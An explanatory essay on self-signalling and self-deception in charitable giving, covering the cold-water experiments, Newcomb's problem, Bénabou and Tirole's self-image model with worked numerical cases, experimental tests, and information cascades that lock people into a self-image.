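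Quattrone and Tversky thought the deniers believed both that they had tried to change their result and that they had not, with one of these beliefs unconscious. The philosopher Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that they tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the unconscious belief. In his view, wanting a healthy heart and thinking that a longer immersion would be a sign of one is enough to make a student keep her arm in the water. She doesn't also need to believe that she is trying to change her result. Mele accepts Quattrone and Tversky's explanation of the denials, which is that most people think pain thresholds are outside their control, so a student could easily assume that the change had just happened to her.

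Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, object that nothing could have pushed the student past her natural limit without registering where that limit was. That seems right, but it may not be much of a problem for Mele, because registering a limit doesn't have to involve believing anything about it.

Later work has found the same pattern. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) told women that pain tolerance was related to their future skin quality. The women's tolerance shifted in the favourable direction, while their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. The same thing happened when participants searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly measured self-control.

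### Why it looks irrational

The students seem to have made a mistake, and a selfish Ana who gives to feel altruistic seems to be making the same one. The argument against her goes like this:

1. Ana already is altruistic or selfish when the appeal arrives.
2. Giving will not change which she is.
3. If a gift is good news, that is only because being altruistic is better than being selfish.
4. A rational person counts in favour of an action only the good that it would bring about.
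5. So the good news gives Ana no reason to give.

The second premise could be false if a person's character changes, but the students' hearts could not change in that way. Philosophers have argued most about the fourth premise, which they usually test on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that she would take only that one, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. *Evidential decision theory* advises her to weigh each outcome by how probable it is given her action:

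$$\sum_{S}P(S\mid x)\,U(x,S)$$

Here $S$ stands for the possible states of the world, in this case whether the closed box is full or empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so she should take one. Under *causal decision theory*, she should consider only what her action can affect. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

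A causal theorist accepts the fourth premise, and an evidential theorist rejects it. Ordinary people don't seem to follow the causal rule consistently. In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her voting would induce like-minded people to vote too. More students said they would vote after reading that theory, although a single vote had the same effect under both.

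Self-signalling still differs from evidential decision theory because, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out, their formula includes the agent's actual type and the evidential one doesn't. If Ana followed evidential decision theory, she would base her choice only on her beliefs, whereas in self-signalling it also depends on how altruistic or selfish she actually is, which she can't observe.

#### The Calvinists

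Calvinists faced a much larger version of Newcomb's problem. They believed that God had decided before their birth who would be saved, and that nothing they did could change this. *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) takes up Max Weber's explanation of why they still worked hard at doing good. Good works could not earn salvation, but they were a sign of it, and so a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation".

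In a 1985 article, Quattrone and Tversky suggested that a Calvinist might have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic. A Catholic could count his good deeds against his bad ones and go to confession, but a single sin was enough to show a Calvinist that he was not among the chosen, and later good deeds could not make up for it. The Calvinist's position resembles Ana's when the charity accepts only $10, since a lapse is much stronger evidence than good conduct.

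#### Feeling the inclination first

One defence of evidential decision theory is that a person who knows her own mind would learn nothing new about herself from her action. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, and Ellery Eells developed it in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). The name comes from an imagined case in which a gene causes both lung disease and an urge to smoke, or tickle, that its carriers can feel and that leads them to smoke. A smoker who notices the tickle already has evidence that she carries the gene. Lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence, so even an evidential theorist can tell her to smoke if she enjoys it.

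Likewise, if Ana gives exactly when she feels sympathy, the gift has no diagnostic value for her until she forgets the feeling. Until then, she should make the same choice under either decision theory.

The defence weakens if Ana can't read her inclination reliably, because her action is redundant as evidence only when her reading is accurate. Suppose that she gives exactly when her inclination to give is strong, that altruistic people have a strong inclination 80% of the time and selfish people 40%, and that she misreads her own one time in four. If it seems weak to her, her probability of being altruistic falls from 0.5 to 0.39. If she then writes the cheque, her inclination must have been strong, and the probability rises to 0.67. If she refuses, it must have been weak, and the probability falls to 0.25. These two figures would be the same if her inclination had seemed strong, because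 her action shows what it actually was.

Real inclinations are probably more like this than like the tickle, at least for people who are unsure of their values. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that decision theory should also help people who lack full self-knowledge. Ana is one of them, and Prelec and Bodner's model is only about such people. But the calculation assumes that she lets her inclination decide. If she overrides a weak inclination to get the good news, the cheque doesn't show that the inclination was strong, and she should discount it.

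#### Prelec's defence and Bovens's answer

Prelec treats the Calvinists' motivation as a psychological fact, without trying to prove them rational, and asks what advice would help someone who has it. His example, adapted from John Monterosso and George Ainslie, is a smoker who wants one cigarette. Deep down the smoker believes either that he will never smoke again or that he will smoke forever, but he isn't conscious of which. Finding out that he will never smoke again would be worth 2 units to him. The cigarette is worth 1 unit if he believes deep down that he will never smoke again, and 3 if he believes that he will smoke forever, because resignation strengthens the craving.

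He will therefore smoke the cigarette only if he believes deep down that he will go on smoking. Prelec would have an adviser tell him that and let him decide. Prelec thinks hypothetical questions, the usual way to help someone clarify his values, won't work here because the answers can't be trusted and only a real choice reveals the values.

In *A Response to Prelec*, Bovens accepts this as a description of how people behave, but he uses the example of a sprinkler to question whether it is good advice. In California it rains mostly in winter, and people mostly turn on their sprinklers in summer. A bush has a 5/6 chance of flowering with rain alone and a 1/6 chance with the sprinkler alone. It will certainly flower with both and certainly won't with neither. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that it is summer and that the bush has only a 1/6 chance. If the sprinkler is off,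 it is probably winter and the chance is 5/6. Seeing the sprinkler on therefore lowers the estimated chance by 2/3, even though turning it on raises the bush's chance of flowering by 1/6 in either season.

For the Calvinist, being among the chosen corresponds to winter, going to heaven to rain, and a pleasurable sin to turning on the sprinkler. Prelec adds the two kinds of utility, which gives the sin a total of 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2, so the Calvinist abstains. Bovens, a causal theorist, says that in a case this simple the Calvinist should sin. He gains 1/6 from sinning whether or not he is among the chosen, and by abstaining he treats his own action as if he had merely observed it.

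People may do this more easily when the situation is vague. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue that self-deceivers act on the world and then choose to treat the action as an observation, which they can do only if the circumstances are vague enough to fit either description. Cold water allows this because nobody knows exactly when the pain becomes intolerable.

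Bovens grants that real cases are rarely so simple. A Calvinist who sins will infer that he is damned, so the sin causes him to lose his peace of mind. A smoker who gives in may lose some of his resolve. If such effects count as consequences, a causal theorist can recommend abstaining too.

This reply removes the third premise in Ana's case. Her gift can be good news because being altruistic is good, but also because she will sleep better if she believes she is altruistic, and the gift does cause that belief. It isn't irrational to give for the sake of a pleasant state of mind. The reply also explains why she might care about her opinion of herself even if nobody else ever hears of the gift.

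If Ana takes her gifts at face value and is selfish, she ends up with a false belief about herself. If she discounts them properly, her self-image can't improve on average, because a correct reasoner's expected posterior equals her prior. In the example with the $35 gift, an altruistic Ana gains $15 of diagnostic utility and a selfish one loses $15. The altruistic Ana also loses $10 of outcome utility by giving $35 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have given. Before she knows which she is, Ana can expect to end up $5 worse off than if she had ignored what her gift would show about her. Each choice is reasonable given how she will interpret it, but she would do better if she cared less about the interpretation.

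### Who is signalling to whom

A signal normally passes from someone who knows something to someone who doesn't, and Ana seems to be both. Some economists explain this by treating her present self as the sender and her future self as the receiver. Ana knows how she feels today, but next year she will remember only the gift and will have to infer her feelings from it, as a stranger would. This explanation doesn't fit the cold-water experiment very well, since the students had deceived themselves within minutes, which left little time to forget.

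Mijović-Prelec and Prelec instead divide the person into two mechanisms that work at the same time. An *actor* chooses what to do and has motives that the other mechanism can't see. An *interpreter* watches the choice, infers the motive and grades it. The actor wants a good grade, if possible better than it deserves, while the interpreter only tries to grade correctly.

They suggest why a mind might work this way. A person pursuing a distant goal, such as a dissertation, has to reward herself for each day's progress. Her feelings and intentions are easy to corrupt, so an interpreter that sees only her actions is harder to fool. This explanation is speculative, and the model does not depend on it.

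It also allows for self-deception that fails. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had produced little in about six years of work but announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish, she threw her drink in his face. If her interpreter took statements at face value, she believed what she had said. But it may have discounted them, in which case the announcement did little to convince her, and she made it anyway because she would have believed the opposite statement all too easily. A belief held that way is fragile, which would explain why she threw the drink.

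#### An experiment with Korean characters

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had 85 Princeton students who didn't know the Korean script classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". An answer was correct if it matched the majority answer of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned two cents. In a second round, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each character appeared, they guessed whether it would be male-like or female-like, and after seeing it they classified it again. Correct guesses and correct classifications each earned two cents, and the students got no feedback until the end.

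A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a rather feminine character can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her judgment this way makes her feel luckier without making her guess more accurate, and it may cost her the two cents for classifying correctly. The experimenters varied the temptation to do this by offering some students a $40 bonus for being among the three most accurate classifiers, and others the same bonus for being among the three most accurate guessers.

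Let $a$ be the value of a correct guess and $c$ the value of a correct classification, each including any hope of the bonus, and let $q$ be the probability of "male" that the student holds deep down. After guessing "male", she classifies the character as male if

$$c\,\big[q-(1-q)\big]+\lambda a\,\big[E(q\mid \text{“male”})-E(q\mid \text{“female”})\big]>0$$

The first term is what she gains by classifying honestly, and the second is the better news that "male" brings about her guess. In the extreme case, she is certain deep down that the character is female ($q=0$), and she always confirms her guesses and knows it. Saying "male" then leaves her with even odds of having guessed right, while saying "female" would prove her wrong. The condition becomes $-c+0.5\lambda a>0$, or $\lambda>2c/a$. If $\lambda$, the weight on good news, is above that level, she will confirm her guess every time, although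 doing so never convinces her of anything. The model also predicts more self-deception when guesses are worth more, and less when classifications are.

The students behaved accordingly. When the bonus rewarded classification, they changed their original classification to match a guess on 18.3% of trials. They changed it on 11.7% of trials when it already agreed with the guess, a rough measure of how inconsistent they were anyway. When the bonus rewarded guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%, so the difference grew from 6.6 to 14.8 percentage points. By a statistical test, 53% of the students in the classification group were self-deceiving, compared with 73% in the guessing group. The most self-deceiving students had been the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second.

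The students also rated their confidence after each classification. Those with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. The boost was largest among people who confirmed about 65% of their guesses and disappeared among those who confirmed many more. Someone guessing blind who seems to be right three times out of four has reason to be suspicious, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that the heavily biased students were at least partly aware of what they were doing. But they did not measure awareness directly, and some of these students were in the group whose bonus didn't depend on guessing, so those students may simply have disliked admitting mistakes. The heavily biased students also confirmed their guesses unusually fast. They would probably have taken longer if they had been talking themselves into seeing the characters differently.

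## A model of giving by people unsure whether they are altruistic

If Ana can signal to herself because she will later forget her reasons, then how much she forgets should affect how much she gives. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole work out this effect in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). In Prelec and Bodner's model, Ana can never look up her type. Here she sees it clearly for a moment and may then lose sight of it:

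1. Ana starts with a prior probability $\rho$ that she is altruistic.
2. When the appeal arrives, she has a moment of insight and learns her type.
3. She gives or refuses. Giving costs her $c_A$ if she is altruistic and $c_S$ if she is selfish, and $c_A$ is no larger than $c_S$.
4. Later, she still remembers the insight with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise she has to infer her type from whether she gave, which she always remembers.

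Cueva and Dessí (2012) test the model in *Charitable Giving, Self-Image and Personality*, and give an instinctive feeling of empathy and a temptation to cheat as examples of such insights. The model treats the insight as infallible. Real feelings are less reliable, but this assumption keeps the algebra short.

Let $x_A$ and $x_S$ be the probabilities that an altruistic and a selfish Ana give. If she has forgotten the insight, Bayes' rule tells her how likely she is to be altruistic after a gift ($\rho_1$) or a refusal ($\rho_0$):

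$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho x_A}{\rho x_A+(1-\rho)x_S},\qquad \rho_0=\frac{\rho(1-x_A)}{\rho(1-x_A)+(1-\rho)(1-x_S)}$$

Suppose that being sure she is altruistic is worth $s$ more to her than being sure she is selfish, with beliefs in between worth proportionate amounts. A gift can improve her self-image only if she forgets the insight, because otherwise she will know her type anyway. So she gives if

$$W(\rho_1-\rho_0)\ge c,\qquad W=s(1-\lambda)$$

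where $c$ is the cost for her type.

The condition is circular because each type's decision to give depends on what a gift implies about the giver's type, which in turn depends on which types give. An equilibrium is a pair of giving probabilities, one for each type, that satisfies two requirements. Each type does what is best for her given how she will later interpret her choice, and that interpretation is correct given what each type does.

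### Why a good self-image might be worth paying for

Besides enjoying a good opinion of herself, Ana may look forward to the life a generous person in her position would have. Bénabou and Henkel point out that this pleasure of anticipation depends on what a person has already built up. Believing that one loves one's family is worth more to someone with many relatives, and a strong faith is more reassuring to someone who has followed its precepts. If Ana has made most of her friends through volunteering, she has more reason to hope that she cares about the cause, and that hope can lead her to give more and more.

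A good self-image can also help her resist temptation, and people seem to adjust their beliefs when they need the motivation. Bénabou and Henkel describe a 2024 study by Felix Bönisch and colleagues, who repeatedly asked students how much studying would improve their exam results. The students' estimates rose by about 20% as the exams approached and dropped sharply afterwards. These beliefs concerned the value of studying rather than the students' own values, but they also seem to have served as motivation.

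Cueva and Dessí note that the equilibrium has the same form whichever of these reasons applies. The reason matters more for whether Ana is better off.

### A worked case

Suppose the charity asks for $5. The good the gift does is worth $3 to Ana if she is altruistic and $1 if she is selfish, so giving costs her $2 or $4 on balance. Being sure of her altruism is worth $20, and she has an even chance of forgetting her insight, so $W$ is $10. Neither type would give if she didn't care about her self-image.

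The model also needs a rule for what Ana would infer from taking an action that nobody in her position is expected to take. A common rule in economics attributes an unexpected action to the type with the most to gain, or the least to lose, by taking it. Under this rule, Ana would conclude that she is altruistic if she unexpectedly gave, because an altruist loses less by giving, and that she is selfish if she unexpectedly refused, because a selfish person gains more by refusing.

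The table gives the solution for people with different priors, assuming that priors are accurate on average, so that 20% of those with a prior of 0.2 are in fact altruistic.

| Prior | Altruistic people who give | Selfish people who give | All who give | Self-image after a gift | Self-image after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 17% | 25% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 38% | 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
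| 0.3 | 100% | 64% | 75% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Same as prior | 0, if anyone refused |
| Above 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1, if anyone gave | Same as prior |

Below 0.4, altruistic people always give and selfish people sometimes do. If selfish people never gave, a gift would prove that the giver was altruistic. It would be worth $10 in self-image, and a selfish person would happily pay $4 for it. If they always gave, a gift would leave the giver's self-image at its prior, which is worth less than $4. So selfish people give just often enough to make a gift worth what it costs them. That requires $10\rho_1=4$, or

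$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)x_S}=0.4$$

The denominator is the share of all people who give, which is therefore $2.5\rho$. When the prior is higher, a gift is more believable as a sign of altruism, so more selfish people can imitate the altruists before a gift loses its value.

At priors between 0.4 and 0.8, everyone gives, so giving teaches people nothing about whether they are altruistic. At a prior of 0.6, refusing would prove to Ana that she was selfish, a loss of self-image that she values at $6, so she prefers to give the $4 even if she is selfish. She is in the same position as when the charity accepted only $10.

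Above 0.8, Ana refuses to give because a gift would barely raise her self-image. If she starts at 0.9, giving could raise it by at most 0.1, which is worth $1 to her, but would cost even an altruist $2. Refusing doesn't lower her self-image either, because everyone with her level of confidence refuses, so her refusal tells her nothing about herself. One explanation of moral licensing is that a good deed raises people's confidence into this range.

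Giving therefore rises with confidence, levels off and then collapses, which Cueva and Dessí describe as a hill-shaped pattern. The collapse occurs only for gifts people make for the sake of their self-image. If the charity had asked for $2 and the gift had still been worth $3 to an altruist, she would have given it at any level of confidence.

### Why the confident stop

The model allows more than one outcome above 0.8. At a prior of 0.9, these are the possibilities, with each person's payoff being the value of her self-image minus any cost of giving:

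| Outcome at a prior of 0.9 | Payoff if altruistic | Payoff if selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | $9 | $9 |
| Five in nine altruistic people give, and no selfish people | $8 | $8 |
| Everyone gives | $7 | $5 |

Bénabou and Tirole discard any equilibrium that is worse for both types than another equilibrium, which leaves only the one where nobody gives. They don't need this step below 0.8, because the rule about unexpected actions already leaves a single equilibrium there.

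Choosing the best outcome for both types would be natural if the players could talk it over, but here they are Ana now and Ana next year, who can't. Suppose she grew up treating any refusal as proof of a bad heart. At a prior of 0.9, she would keep giving to avoid that proof, and so would never find out that she could refuse harmlessly. If everyone thought this way, giving would reach 100% at a prior of 0.4 and stay there. In this example, the whole downward slope of the hill depends on which of the possible outcomes people settle on. Bénabou and Henkel note a similar ambiguity about people who avoid information about themselves. A person may develop a habit of "positive thinking" or one of "know thyself", and either can sustain itself.

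The rule about unexpected gifts also matters. If an unexpected gift didn't change Ana's opinion of herself, nobody would gain by being the first to give, and an equilibrium without giving would exist at every prior.

### Better memory and less giving

Suppose Ana's chance of remembering her insight rises from 50% to 75%, perhaps because she starts a diary. Her gifts matter less to her later self-image, so $W$ falls from $10 to $5. A selfish Ana will now pay $4 only if a gift raises her self-image to 0.8. The share of people who give falls to $1.25\rho$, so at a prior of 0.2 it drops from 50% to 25%.

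All the altruistic people at that prior still give. The decline comes from the selfish people, whose giving falls from 38% to 6%, so each remaining gift is better evidence of altruism. Confident people also stop giving at a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.8, so nobody gives at 0.7, where everyone used to. If Ana always remembered her insight, $W$ would be zero and she would never give for the sake of her self-image.

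The results would be the same if her memory stayed as it was but she cared half as much about being altruistic. Only the product of the two enters the model, so an observer who saw her giving decline could not tell which had changed.

### Whether the giver is better off

When Ana wants a good self-image for its own sake, giving to get one leaves her worse off on average, as in the example with the $35 gift. Her self-image can't improve on average, so the cost of giving is a pure loss. At a prior of 0.2, the expected cost is

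$$0.2\times\$2+0.8\times0.375\times\$4=\$1.60$$

At 0.6, where everyone gives, it is $2.80. At 0.9 it is zero.

The prior must be below 0.2 for altruistic people to be better off than if neither type ever gave. An altruistic Ana who gives ends up with a self-image worth $4 and pays $2 for it, which leaves her with a net $2. If neither type ever gave, she would keep her prior, which is worth $3 when it is 0.3. She would prefer that, but she can't refuse to give without looking selfish to herself.

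This counts only the effects on the giver. At a prior of 0.2, the charity receives an average of $2.50 from each person it asks, which could easily do more good than the $1.60 loss does harm.

The result can be different when a good self-image helps with self-control. Suppose Ana has promised to tutor a child for a year and is tempted to quit halfway. The effort of finishing would be as bad for her as losing $8. Finishing would be worth $20 to her in the long run if she is altruistic and nothing if she is selfish. But when the effort is due, she gives later benefits only half their weight. She will finish only if $0.5\times20q\ge8$, where $q$ is her self-image, so $q$ must be at least 0.8. If she starts at 0.5 and has forgotten her insight, she will quit, although finishing would be worth $2 on average after subtracting the effort.

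Now suppose that the charity asks for its $5 before the temptation comes, and that Ana's self-image matters only for the tutoring. An altruistic Ana pays the $2 cost of giving, later infers from her gift that she cares, and finishes the year. She gains $20 − $8 − $2 = $10. A selfish Ana has no reason to imitate her, because fooling herself would only make her finish a job that is worth nothing to her. Before Ana knows her type, the chance to give is worth $5 to her on average. Someone who fully weighed later benefits would gain only $3, because she would have finished the tutoring even with a self-image of 0.5. The other $2 comes from helping Ana resist temptation.

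But a flattering self-image doesn't always strengthen self-control. Bénabou and Henkel report that when Afras Sial, Justin Sydnor and Dmitry Taubinsky asked people how often they had been to the gym, over 70% overestimated. These false memories made people too optimistic about their willpower and less interested in arrangements that would commit them to going.

### Looking for the hill

Cueva and Dessí tested the hill-shaped prediction with students at Cambridge, who received £10 each and could give any part of it to a charity. Before deciding, the students learned what one or two other participants had given. In some sessions they read the amount on a screen, and in others the donor stood up and held a card showing it while the experimenters waited outside. The students' own gifts were always anonymous. Seeing the donor was meant to make them think about what a gift reveals about the giver,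 without exposing them to judgment.

In the model, this amounts to a larger weight on self-image. If $W$ rises from $5 to $10, giving goes from 25% to 50% at a prior of 0.2 and from nothing to 100% at 0.7, and stays at zero at 0.9. People in the middle should respond most. Cueva and Dessí divided 106 students into three groups by their score on a personality scale, which stood in for confidence in their own goodness. Their average gifts were:

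| Score | Donation shown on screen | Donor stands up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £2.86 | £2.71 |
| Medium | £1.64 | £3.91 |
| High | £4.33 | £2.08 |

The middle group more than doubled its giving, as the model predicts. Cueva and Dessí found a similar pattern when they used the personality questionnaire to draw students' attention to themselves. Among students who only saw donations on a screen, those with medium scores gave more if they had answered the 155 questions a week before the experiment instead of just after donating, while those with high scores gave less.

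The model does not predict that the high group's gifts would halve when a donor stood up. Cueva and Dessí suggest that thinking about their image may have crowded out these students' other reasons for giving. The measure of confidence is also a problem. It is a scale called Social Potency, on which people score highly if they see themselves as persuasive and enjoy taking charge. The scale correlates with general self-confidence, but someone can be sure she can run a meeting and unsure whether she is kind. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a hill in moral self-image than of differences in how people react when attention is drawn to the self.

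An experiment on status suggests that a more secure self-image can reduce the need for reassurance. Bénabou and Henkel describe how Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked Indonesian bank customers to write about a recent experience that had made them proud. This raised the customers' self-esteem and lowered their demand for "platinum" credit cards. The result resembles the far side of the hill, where a more secure self-image reduces giving, although a platinum card is meant to show success, not virtue.

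The model also predicts that people should give more readily when the expected cost is lower. If the charity collects Ana's pledge only half the time, her expected cost falls by half, and at a prior of 0.1 the share of people who pledge should rise from 25% to 50%. Regner and Matthey (2017), in *Actions and the self*, tested this with 128 students in Germany. One player could send money to another, and the experimenters tripled it. The recipient then chose how much to return if the return was certain to go through, and how much if it had a 90%, 80% or, in half of the sessions, 50% chance. If the return failed, the recipient kept the money.

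Recipients returned less, on average, when their transfer was less likely to go through. Twice as many people reduced their returns under uncertainty as increased them. Regner and Matthey conclude that more people used the uncertainty as an excuse to return less than used it to gain a good self-image at a lower expected cost. Some of those who returned more may have been trying to make up for the transfers that would fail, rather than to improve their self-image.

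Bénabou and Tirole's full model can explain this result because it lets people treat some actions as uninformative about themselves. If Ana can tell herself that a pledge hardly counts when it may never go through, refusing it does little damage to her self-image. But a model that can explain both more giving and less is hard to refute unless it also predicts when people will accept such an excuse.

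### Changing the assumptions

The two types are a bigger simplification than they look. In the worked case, a prior of 0.9 means both that Ana has a high opinion of herself and that she has little doubt about it. Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2026), in *Moral Licensing*, use a version in which generosity can take any value, which makes it possible to separate the two. They describe a person who cares what others think, but say the theory applies in the same way to self-image. Let $v$ be the satisfaction someone gets from helping, $c$ the cost and $\mu$ the weight on her image. Everyone whose $v$ is above a cutoff $v^*$ gives, and the person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent:

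$$v^*-c+\mu\big[E(v\mid v\ge v^*)-E(v\mid v<v^*)\big]=0$$

The bracket is the difference between the average generosity of people who give and of people who refuse.

Suppose a gift costs $8, $\mu$ is 1, and Ana expects about $7 of satisfaction from giving. If she knows only that the true figure is between $2 and $12, with every value equally likely, the bracket is $5, the cutoff is $3, and there is a 90% chance that she will give. If she narrows the range to $6 to $8, the bracket shrinks to $1, the cutoff rises to $7, and the chance falls to 50%. If she knows the figure is between $6.80 and $7.20, the cutoff is $7.80 and she will certainly refuse. If she is as unsure as she was at first but has a higher opinion of herself, with a range of $4 to $14, the cutoff is again $3 and she will certainly give.

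In this version, people stop giving because they are sure how generous they are, so even someone who was sure that she was only moderately generous would stop.

The decline also no longer depends on picking the best of several equilibria, because each of these examples has only one. With two types, a person who has a 0.9 probability of being altruistic could still be entirely selfish, so refusing could give them terrible news about themselves. When the range of possible types is narrow, even the worst news is mild. Hong and colleagues show that there can again be several equilibria if image matters enough and a refusal looks worse when fewer people refuse.

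The worked case also assumes that equal rises in Ana's self-image are worth the same to her. She may instead care more about not seeing herself as selfish than about seeing herself as a saint. If the value of her self-image is proportional to its square root, for example, a rise from 0 to 0.25 is worth as much as a rise from 0.25 to 1. Everyone then gives at priors from 0.16 to 0.64, and nobody gives above that. Giving still rises and then falls with the prior, but the range shifts so much that nobody gives at a prior of 0.7, where everyone gave before. Anyone testing the model would need to know how people value their self-image as well as how confident they are that they are altruistic.

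Another weak point is the model's assumption that Ana remembers her actions perfectly. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Ryan Carlson and colleagues in which people divided money with a stranger who had no say, and later recalled how much they gave. People remembered giving more than they actually had given, but their memories were unbiased if a computer had made the choice for them. Suppose Ana forgets half of her refusals and doesn't realise it. At a prior of 0.6, a refusal will leave her with an average self-image of 0.3, worth $3. If she is selfish, giving will bring her a self-image worth $6 but cost her $4, leaving $2. So she will refuse, and giving will no longer be universal.

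In Flörchinger (2026), *A model of moral balancing under motivated reasoning*, people process evidence about themselves with a bias toward a favourable conclusion. The stronger this bias, the more selfishly they tend to behave. Flörchinger concludes that voluntary good behaviour is unlikely to last and that policy has to compensate. This is more pessimistic than Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which selfish people can keep giving indefinitely because they fear an honest judgement of themselves.

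Finally, the model holds Ana's values fixed, which matters most for confident people. If generosity needs practice, Ana may slowly become more selfish after she stops giving at 0.9, while her opinion of herself stays the same. Her first gift may also make the next one easier, whatever it shows about her.

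## How early actions shape later ones

Two people with the same values can end up behaving differently because their first few decisions happened to differ. This *path dependence* can arise in two ways. An early gift might change what Ana believes about her values without changing the values themselves, in which case she can be permanently wrong about herself. Or the gift might change her values. She may then become generous by giving, so her early gifts help make her later opinion of herself true.

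### Locking in on the wrong self-image

Suppose Ana is either altruistic or selfish, her type never changes, and she starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Each appeal leaves her feeling either sympathy or indifference, and the feeling matches her true type 70% of the time. She gives if she thinks she is more likely to be altruistic than selfish. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she goes by how she feels that day. She later remembers what she did but not what she felt.

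At the first appeal, she has only her feeling to go on, so her action shows what she felt. If she feels the same way at the second appeal, she does the same thing again. If she feels differently, the two signals cancel and she follows the new one, so her second action also shows what she felt at the time.

If she has given twice, her odds of being altruistic are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84. If the third appeal leaves her indifferent, the probability falls to 0.70, which is still high enough for her to give. By the fourth appeal, she has forgotten the indifference, and she can't infer it from her third gift because she would have given whatever she felt. The probability therefore returns to 0.84, and she will give to every later appeal for the same reason. In this state, called *lock-in*, new evidence no longer changes what she does. If she had refused the first two appeals,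 she would have been locked into refusing.

If her first two actions differ, they cancel and she starts again from even odds. Let $e$ be the probability that she eventually locks in on the wrong self-image. Two misleading signals in a row have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, two correct ones 0.49, and one of each 0.42. So

$$e=0.09+0.42\,e,\qquad e=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx0.16$$

It usually happens fast. There is a 93% chance that she has locked in by the end of the sixth appeal.

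The calculation comes from the theory of *information cascades*, which economists developed in 1992 to explain why people in a crowd copy one another. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a classroom game. An urn holds three balls, either two blue and one yellow or the reverse. Each student privately draws a ball, puts it back and guesses the majority colour aloud. If the first two students both say "blue", everyone after them says "blue" too, whatever they draw. In Ana's case, her earlier selves take the place of the earlier students. *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change* (Hirshleifer and Welch, 2002) applies the same idea to a single person or firm that remembers its actions but not the reasons for them.

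The 16% figure depends on what Ana does when the odds are even. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which people toss a coin in that case, and its formula gives a 25% chance of locking in wrongly. Two matching actions are then weaker evidence, because the second may have come from the coin.

Ana's reasoning is sound. Unlike someone who counts every gift as fresh evidence, she never becomes more than 84% confident once she is locked in, and she is right 84% of the time. But she learns nothing from what she feels afterwards. If she had written down her feelings at 21 appeals and gone with the majority, she would have had less than a 3% chance of being wrong.

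The order of her feelings also matters more than it should. She will give forever if she feels sympathy at the first two appeals and indifference at the next two, but she will refuse forever if the order is reversed. Someone who remembered all four feelings would be equally likely to give or refuse in either case.

#### Getting out

One piece of contrary evidence that Ana remembers can be enough to make her actions depend on her feelings again, so that she can learn from them. Suppose a friend who is right about such things 70% of the time tells her that she is selfish. Her estimate of the probability that she is altruistic drops from 0.84 to 0.70. If the next appeal leaves her indifferent, it drops to even odds and she refuses. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades *fragile* because so little evidence can end them. Even a long-standing cascade rests on little more evidence than a single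 person has.

She could also ignore her record now and then and act on how she feels that day. Peres and colleagues prove that the best long-run policy is to do this less and less often, with a probability inversely proportional to the number of appeals so far. For signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a rate of about one appeal in ten by the 240th. Under this policy, her chance of acting on the wrong self-image shrinks toward zero. She doesn't have to remember which gifts she made this way, as long as she knows how often she makes them.

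Lock-in also depends on how finely she can vary her response. It can still happen if she chooses among several fixed amounts instead of just giving or refusing. But if she could give any amount, and gave a little less whenever she felt a little less moved, she could later tell from the amounts how moved she had been. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades don't form when actions respond to every change in the private signal.

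Lock-in also weakens when circumstances change. Suppose that, once Ana has locked in, there is a 5% chance before each new appeal that her type is redrawn. Her old gifts gradually become weaker evidence of her current type, and by the eleventh appeal her feelings can change her decision again. Hirshleifer and Welch find that forgetting their reasons makes people stick to old policies more when circumstances are stable, but can make them do so less when circumstances are volatile. This may be because a person who has only an outdated record of her actions has little evidence to weigh against a passing mood.

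The illustration assumes that Ana always becomes more willing to give as her opinion of herself rises. In the hill-shaped result, where people give for the sake of their self-image, more confidence makes them less willing to give after a certain point.

### Never finding out

So far Ana has received a signal at every appeal, whatever she did. But she can learn some things about her values only by acting. If she has never given, she may not know whether she would like it, and she won't find out by refusing again.

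Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, describe someone who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn contains 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls, but she doesn't know this, and after each draw she learns only whether she has won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins 39% of the time, which is more than one in three, so she may reasonably conclude that green is the most common colour. Betting on black would win half the time, but she would have to try it to find out, so nothing she sees contradicts her belief.

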